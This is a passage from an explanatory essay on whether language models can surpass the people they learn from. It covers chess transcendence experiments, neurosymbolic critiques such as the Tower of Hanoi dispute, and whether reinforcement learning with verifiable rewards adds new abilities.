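Whether the vote helps depends on how the experts' mistakes are distributed. If 40% of players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six worse moves, then at a temperature of 0.5 the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the others have 0.1² = 0.01 each. The model therefore plays the best move with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. If the other 60% of players all make the same mistake instead, the weights are 0.16 and 0.36, and the probability of the best move falls to about 31%.

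| Temperature | Best move, errors scattered | Best move, 60% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first case the model always finds a move that most players miss, while in the second it never finds the move, although just as many players found it. The earlier question, which seven in ten writers get wrong, is like the second case if those seven all give the same wrong answer. A low temperature would then make the model wrong every time.

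Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote also works when each expert is reliable in one area and guesses at random everywhere else, even if most of them don't know the answer. Suppose only one of ten such experts knows the answer to a question with twenty possible answers. That expert contributes 10% of the total probability to the right answer, and the nine guessers spread their 90% evenly, adding 4.5% to each answer. The right answer then has 14.5% and each wrong one has 4.5%, so at a low enough temperature the model picks the right answer nearly every time. Real people rarely guess at random, however, and those who don't know a subject often believe the same plausible falsehood.

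### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They made three datasets, which excluded players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. New Lichess accounts start at 1500, so none of these were strong players. Each network had 50 million parameters and received only the written moves and result of each game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. If a network failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

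The researchers then measured each network's rating in 300 games against the Stockfish engine at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, where the network almost always plays its most likely move, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network with a cap of 1000 was therefore rated up to 500 points above the best players it had learned from. At a temperature of 1 the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from at any temperature.

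The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In the games the researchers analysed, lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

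Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its teachers were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player with extra random mistakes. The researchers found less variety in players' moves in the data with the higher caps. They could compare only positions that many games had reached, which excludes most of the middle game, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also account for both successful networks ending up at about the same level, because the vote removes players' individual mistakes but not the misunderstandings that nearly all of them share.

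The experiment shows that a model trained to imitate weak players can play better than any of them. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a rating of 1500 is far below the best human play, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A model trained on grandmasters' games would be a more relevant test. By their explanation, it should gain little, because the best players make fewer random mistakes and more of their remaining errors are probably shared.

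### Three routes past the sources

Voting is only one way a model can combine its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it skill denoising and adds two others, skill selection and skill generalization. Each requires a different kind of variety in the training data. To test them, the researchers built a large web of facts about fictional people, places and occupations, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. They created simulated experts, each with partial or mistaken knowledge, and trained language models on text the experts produced.

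Denoising requires experts who make different mistakes. In the experiment, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about twenty experts give the right answer, while the other eighty give many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

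Selection works even if most people share the same misconception, provided that they write less about the subject than those who understand it. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is the reward an expert would earn on a question, g is the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. The inequality means that, on the whole, the better expert on a question must also have written more about it. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right about 90% of questions in their own profession and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own subject, a model that copies the proportions exactly will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, which beats both of them without any change in temperature. If each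 writes half of the text on both subjects, the model will be right only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to the 84% case, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about areas they did not understand.

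Generalization is the most interesting route for superintelligence, since it covers questions that no expert can answer. Suppose one author knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river in the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might. The model needs examples of facts being combined to learn how to do this. Abreu and colleagues supplied up to 80,000 examples, each combining two facts from a single expert's area, and then asked questions that required facts from two different areas.

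A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. The model knew nearly all of the individual facts, so it usually failed because it did not combine them. Rewording the training text in various ways raised the score only to 37%. When the researchers let the model write out the intermediate step, the name of the town, it scored above 60%. This splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The result suggests that models' ability to combine scattered knowledge depends heavily on the reasoning they now write out before answering, and that tests requiring an immediate answer may understate what they can do.

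Real discoveries sometimes have this form. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another reported unusually thick blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave this some support. A language model has read far more unconnected literatures than any researcher, so it could find many such links. But medical papers are much messier than the simulated facts of Abreu and colleagues, and a link is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

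### Skill discovery

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery." They do not develop the idea, but it presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had and that a model cannot assemble from their abilities. AGI Friday describes a similar gap in mathematics, with a distinction it credits to Grant Sanderson, who makes educational math videos. An AI system might solve an open problem by laboriously working through a very long proof, by connecting the problem to an idea from another area, or by constructing a new body of theory. Connecting ideas across areas resembles skill generalization, while constructing new theory is much closer to skill discovery.

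A low temperature makes this harder. If, in the position where players scatter their errors, one player in a thousand tries a strange sacrifice that is better than anything the others have considered, the model plays it once in a thousand games at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it plays it about once in 220,000, because lowering the temperature suppresses all unpopular moves, and brilliant ones cannot be distinguished from blunders by their frequency.

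Human ratings can help to some extent, because people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on human judgements of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. But a sufficiently strange chess sacrifice may look like a blunder to every rater.

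This is why people who expect models to go well beyond their sources usually rely on reinforcement learning with a reward that does not depend on opinion. The model has a 63% chance of trying the sacrifice at least once in a thousand attempts at a temperature of 1. If the sacrifice wins the game, the reward makes the move more likely next time, even if few people would have played it. If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing only against itself, though the website notes that Go is much simpler than the real world.

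However, a move the model would play only once in a billion attempts will probably never appear in training, so no reward can reinforce it. Pretraining might still supply the smaller steps that lead to such a move, each common enough for the model to try and useful enough to earn a reward.

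## The view that neural networks need symbolic components

A third group of researchers thinks that neural networks recognise patterns well but are bad at reliable planning and strict logic, whatever data they learn from. They think these tasks need explicit symbols and rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not enough, and they consider hybrid systems the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

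Advocates of hybrid systems claim that they are more reliable than neural networks alone, that they are cheaper, and that they are necessary for superintelligence. These claims need different evidence, and nearly all the experiments concern the first two. Even if hybrids are more reliable and cheaper, they may not be necessary for superintelligence, because an expensive system that often makes mistakes can still be very capable.

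### Rules that apply to anything

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s for combining neural networks with symbolic components. Much of his case concerns variable binding, the assignment of a particular value to a placeholder such as x. A symbolic program can contain the rule "if the input is x, output x" and apply it to any value of x. Marcus trained small networks on this rule, using only even numbers written in binary. They handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the part of each network that produced the last digit had learned to produce 0 every time. A person who saw the same examples would probably have guessed the rule.

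Marcus made the wider case for symbolic components in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He argued that language puts sentences inside other sentences and that people keep a record of each individual as it changes over time, much as a database does for each customer, whereas most neural networks use plain lists of numbers. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), a survey co-written by Artur d'Avila Garcez, another long-standing advocate, adds that formal models of abstract thought use logic and symbolic structures such as trees and graphs.

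We can learn little about current language models from the binary experiment. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text and can copy tokens from one place to another, so it can easily repeat a word it has never seen. It is less clear that a model can apply a rule correctly hundreds of times in a row, which long plans require.

### Kambhampati's generate-and-test loop

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot plan on their own but are very useful as part of a planning system. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues point out that a model uses the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. Some questions in logic can take arbitrarily long to settle, so a model that immediately answers "yes" or "no"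 cannot be working them out. This argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can use more tokens on harder questions.

Kambhampati and colleagues also tested models on Blocks World, where a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems, but only 4% when the actions and objects were given misleading names. The same change reduced Claude 3 Opus's score, without an example, from 59% to zero. New names make no difference to a symbolic planner, so they concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans.

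GPT-4 was no better at checking answers. In one experiment it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Asking it to criticise its own solutions made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, therefore leaves the checking to other software:

1. The language model reads the problem and guesses a plan.
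2. Translation modules, which may use language models themselves, convert the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. A group of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example by simulating every action or adding up the costs. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these can be language models.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

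A critic may simply reject the plan, list everything wrong with it, or suggest part of a better one. People help build the critics' model of the domain and clarify the user's request, but they don't take part in the loop.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of Blocks World problems and 70% of problems in a delivery domain called Logistics. In the version of Blocks World with misleading names, it solved only about 10%. Any plan the critics accept is correct according to their model of the problem, but the language model still has to come up with it. If GPT-4 had a 34% chance of solving any Blocks World problem on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of them. The actual figure of 82% suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems.

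Better models have since reduced the need for the loop in these domains. Later in 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Without an external checker, it solved 97.8% of Blocks World problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names. The title's claim that language models can't plan is therefore too strong for models trained this way. The argument for a checker still holds where mistakes would be serious, because o1-preview still failed on some problems in both sets.

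### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the method stays the same.

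In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models that write out long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits (64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models). They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it.

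Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the most widely shared reply, made three main objections. Lawsen credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke, but one of its objections was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had marked models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that five pairs is the limit. Apple's revised paper considers only the solvable sizes and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

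Lawsen's objection about output length is less convincing. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, but eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were stopping early to keep their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But the moves in a shortened answer should still be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255.

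The third objection concerned the form of the answer. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers replied that standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is a fair reply if we want to know what a model can do unaided, but Lawsen's test is more relevant to what a model can do with a program interpreter.

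A sudden collapse can also result from small, steady errors, as in LeCun's calculation about tokens. Applied to moves, the same formula gives these chances of completing the shortest solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Apple tested part of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random token sampling as the cause, but a model's most likely token can also be wrong. However, a fixed error rate does not fit all the results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the method is the same.

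*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how little outside structure it takes to fix the problem. Its system solved a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million steps by giving each step to a separate call to a language model. The system asks for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of the others, and it discards responses that show signs of confusion. Suppose that each vote is independently right with probability p and that there is only one rival answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

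(1 − p)ᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so a run of a million steps would probably still contain a mistake. With k = 4, the whole run would succeed about 99% of the time.

The language models of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they worked alone, as Marcus and Kambhampati would expect. But a simple program that divides up the work and counts votes made them reliable at this procedure. The system needs no symbolic planner, although under a broad definition the program itself makes it a hybrid.

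### The Tufts robot study

Marcus cites a Tufts University experiment in support of the Apple paper. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm solve the Tower of Hanoi with coloured blocks. They compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written command into movements). They fine-tuned π0 on 300 recordings, half of them complete three-block solutions.

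The hybrid was trained on only 50 demonstrations of simple stacking and no Hanoi solutions. People had labelled the transitions between stacking tasks, and a logic solver used them to infer what each action requires and changes. A standard symbolic planner finds the sequence of actions that solves a puzzle, a network locates the blocks in the camera images, and other small networks control the arm.

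The researchers also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan one instruction at a time. The success rates come from 50 attempts at each task:

| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The three-block result seems to reflect poor execution more than poor planning. Three blocks take seven moves, and if each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed about 38% of the time, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. This calculation is rough because the failures were not independent, but Duggan and colleagues also mostly blame clumsy execution, such as repeatedly missing a block. Even the version given a correct plan never finished.

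The four-block result fits Marcus's interpretation better. With an 87% chance of making each of the 15 moves, π0 should have succeeded in about one attempt in eight, but it never did. It seemed to be repeating the three-block routine, which starts by putting the top block on a different platform than the four-block solution requires. Even the version given correct instructions did this. Both versions had learned one sequence of movements too closely to adapt it.

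The study's headline results are weaker evidence about language models than they appear. When the researchers showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and goal and explained the rules, it wrote a perfect plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest. Two much smaller models never wrote a valid plan. A hybrid with GPT-5 as its planner would therefore have done fairly well, though probably not as well as one with a symbolic planner.

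Other work from 2026 supports the claim about reliability more broadly. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model identifies the relevant facts about a simulated household and a symbolic search finds the plan. The system completed 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks on two benchmarks, and a small model used this way was more reliable than a much larger one that acted directly. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) also found that symbolic search beat direct planning by a wide margin, including on the Tower of Hanoi.

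However, a planner does not need hand-written symbols. In *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a real robot arm completed a four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a world model learned from recordings of its own play. Vector quantization turns continuous data into a limited set of learned codes, so a network that uses it learns something like its own symbols.

### Cheaper systems

The Tufts hybrid had its largest advantage in training time and energy use. Training it took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules. Fine-tuning π0 took more than 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules, about 80 times as much energy, not counting the energy that went into the original π0. A three-block attempt took 0.83 kilojoules with the hybrid and 7.96 with π0. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* suggests that current language models may be the wrong foundation for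 efficient, reliable AI, but the experiment can't show that. Marcus himself says that the hybrid was built for one purpose, while people use language models for thousands.

A more extreme example is AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AlexNot generates small programs and keeps altering the best ones, looking for short programs that reproduce the examples with few errors. It relies on built-in pattern-matchers for basic ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting.

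AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. In February 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 77%, for roughly a dollar per puzzle. Gemini solved nearly six times as large a share at well over 20,000 times the cost, though the comparison is approximate because the scores come from different sets of puzzles. AlexNot is good evidence that symbolic methods can be very cheap, but not that they can match frontier language models, even on puzzles designed to be hard for neural networks.

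Case and Danger do not want to go back to purely symbolic AI. They also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the previous year's ARC contest. The pair scored 31.53% under the contest's strict computing limits, which they report was better than either system alone.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose using symbols mainly to produce training data. They think language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already developed precise abstractions. For other fields, they would build such abstractions first, for example as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. In medicine, one link might record that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that the enzyme breaks down a second drug. Software could follow the two links and write a question about the danger of taking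 both drugs together, along with its answer.

A small language model would then train on many such questions, ordered into a curriculum. Belova and colleagues imagine "societies" of these specialists, with another model sending each part of a question to the right one. Some specialists could run on a phone, which would greatly reduce the energy needed to answer a question. Belova and colleagues expect to avoid model collapse because the training answers come from the graph rather than from another model's predictions.

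They call the result domain-specific superintelligence, meaning superhuman ability in one field, which is far less than Bostrom's definition requires. It is also unclear how the specialist models would get beyond human knowledge. A graph contains what people have put into it, and mistakes in the graph become mistakes in the training data. Following several links can produce conclusions that nobody has drawn before, as Swanson did with fish oil, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded.

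### Objections from Sutton, LeCun and Hinton

The best-known objection to building in symbols is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues from the history of AI that systems built on human knowledge lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He later repeated this argument to Patel. He still held this view in 2025, when he told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in an article *Scientific American* reprinted as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

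Sutton's history is a good argument against projects like Cyc. Since 1984, its developers have written more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as "people love their children", without producing anything close to general intelligence. But Sutton recommends two general methods, learning and search, and searching through explicit moves is a symbolic technique. A proof checker or program interpreter also contains few human opinions about the world. The Bitter Lesson therefore counts heavily against hand-written knowledge and much less against hybrids that learn most of what they know.

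Advocates also argue that symbolic components reduce the amount of data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about how they are arranged. She told *Nature* that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. Sutton could reply that such advantages shrink as data and computing get cheaper. This argument is stronger for pictures of coloured balls, which a computer can generate endlessly, than for robots or medicine, where each example may be expensive.

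Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. If a logical rule returns only 1 for "satisfied" or 0 for "broken", a small change in the network's parameters usually doesn't change the result, so gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust them.

There are at least two ways round this. One is to calculate the probability that the rule holds, as De Smet and De Raedt do. In their example of the happy mathematicians, that probability was 0.68. If c is the probability that the person has coffee, and the other two probabilities stay fixed, the formula becomes

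F = 1 − 0.64(1 − c)

Raising c by 0.01 therefore raises F by 0.0064, which gives gradient descent a direction. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Exact calculation is practical only when the rules have enough structure to allow shortcuts.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which uses the checker's output only as a reward, so the checker can be any program. LeCun identifies a real obstacle to putting logic inside a network, but it doesn't apply to a checker outside the network.

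Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, made a more sweeping objection in 2015. *The Next Decade in AI* recounts that he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the invisible substance that physicists once thought light waves had to travel through. Physicists later explained light without the aether, and Hinton expected that thought would be explained without symbols. Marcus replied that researchers' preference for networks without symbols came from the culture of their profession and had no basis in logic. The successes of language models since then have supported Hinton's view as it applies to language, and few people would now argue that a system needs hand-written grammar. They have done less to settle whether a system needs symbolic components for long calculations and proofs.

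### Whether superintelligence requires symbols

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, the vast majority of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Most thought that AI would also need to rely heavily on symbolic methods, according to Scientific American. The survey is useful evidence of what the field believed, but it predates the mathematical results of 2026. The society also has a long history of symbolic research, so its members may favor symbolic methods more than AI researchers in general do.

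The human brain complicates the arguments of both sides. People do logic and algebra with networks of neurons, and nobody has found a separate theorem prover in the brain. This suggests that a suitable network could learn to handle symbols without a symbolic component. Marcus allows for this possibility and calls a network that carries out symbolic operations "implementational". But people are slow and unreliable at long mental calculations, so they use paper, notation and computers. Modern science would be impossible without these tools.

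If a superintelligence also needed such tools, this would not be much of an obstacle for language models, because they can already write and run programs, as Lawsen's Hanoi test illustrates. The symbolic part is then an ordinary interpreter and code that the model wrote for itself. The need for hybrids would count against language models reaching superintelligence only if the symbols had to be part of the network's own reasoning. None of these experiments tests that stronger claim, because in all the successful hybrids the symbolic planner or checker is a separate program.

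Mao hopes that networks will eventually invent symbols and algorithms new to people, much as mathematicians once introduced π. This would require more than running a known procedure without mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi cannot test this ability because people worked out how to solve the puzzle in the nineteenth century.

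## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning is the main hope for getting language models to surpass the people whose writing they learned from, but the first answers it rewards come from the base model. If it only makes the base model's occasional good answers more common, pretraining on human text still determines which problems the model can solve, and a version of the imitation ceiling may remain.

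### How verifiable rewards change a model

Training with verifiable rewards repeats the cycle described earlier: the model writes a group of answers to a problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Many researchers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which sets the size of each adjustment by comparing an answer with the rest of its group. If the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer's advantage is

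A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update pushes the probability of the answer's tokens up or down in proportion to A.

In the earlier example, three of sixteen attempts were right, so the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 2.08 and each wrong one −0.48. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

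Under this formula, the model learns nothing when all sixteen attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and point out that the problems just beyond a model's ability, which it most needs to learn from, are the most likely to produce such groups. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of sixteen will contain a right answer only 1.6% of the time, so the model will usually learn nothing from that problem.

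*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model technically gives every possible text a probability above zero. In practice, it matters whether a right answer turns up within the number of attempts developers can run. The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier problems can raise its chances on a harder one it has never solved. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens and how much it helps.

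### Pass@k

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers let it try many times. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over all the problems. Consider a test of 100 problems. A base model solves each of them 2% of the time, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40.

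| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer. But the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts, and by 256 it solves nearly all of the problems, including the 40 that the trained model can no longer solve. This can't be predicted from the score at k = 1, because a base model that always solved two problems and never the other 98 would also score 2% on the first attempt, but would still score 2% after 256.

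### Yue and colleagues' crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

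The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones and removes some.

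The loss in these runs is modest, about five points after 450 steps. In a comparison of six training algorithms, one ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. The evidence for a loss is weaker than the evidence that the trained models gained almost nothing at high k while their first-attempt scores more than doubled.

Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This training, called distillation, raised the whole curve well above the base model's. This suggests that reinforcement learning was limited by the methods the model found in its own attempts, not by the size of the network.

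If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining limits a model trained with reinforcement learning to answers that its base model can produce in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. Their result doesn't establish how high that limit is, and it may be above human ability. The base model's attempts may include answers that no person has given, such as a chess sacrifice that it plays once in a thousand games. Training that turned such an answer into the model's usual one would count as mere "sharpening" by their measure, but it could still take the model past the best people.

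### Longer training

One reply is that 450 steps are too few. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. The training penalised the model for straying from a reference model, which helps to keep its answers varied, and NVIDIA periodically reset that reference model. The ProRL paper reports that the trained model learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts.

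Wu and colleagues checked this claim problem by problem. They gave ProRL's models and the starting model, from which those models were trained, the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 on mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck would account for some of these differences, since a model that solves a question about once in 8,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given test, but luck should produce about as many gains as losses.

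On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the original and trained models both solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt and the original 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original 40%. On three other puzzles the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, so ProRL's developers were right that the training added some abilities. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they tested, although the difference was tiny at 14 billion parameters, where one model gained 8 questions and lost 23. Several of these researchers also work on ProRL's successor, so they had no obvious reason to judge ProRL harshly.

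That successor, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), reports that ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps, when the model was writing 16 answers per problem. *BroRL* continued the training with 512 answers per problem, and the model's maths scores started to rise again. This is plausible because larger groups are more likely to include rare correct solutions. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 1.6% of groups of 16, but in 40% of groups of 512. The stall was therefore partly a result of the training setup. However, better average scores do not show that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before.

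*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. This fits ProRL's few gains, but on two maths benchmarks Wu and colleagues saw the trained model's coverage rise partway through training and then end below its starting point.

### Lucky guesses

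Another objection is that high-k scores overstate the base model's ability. Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. A trained model tends to repeat the same few answers, so it is less likely to find the right one by luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested, and uses a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. It reports that the base model often reached right answers through flawed steps, and concludes that the training encourages correct reasoning. The judge can make mistakes, though the researchers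 ran it several times on each solution.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On one set of simpler maths questions, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered. On AIME, the base model gave sound solutions to five problems and the trained model to four, which is too few to show much.

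It is also hard to say what counts as sound reasoning. One base-model solution that the paper gives as an example of correct reasoning calculates how many residents of a town own all four of a set of items. The model chooses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it still gets the right answer, 73.

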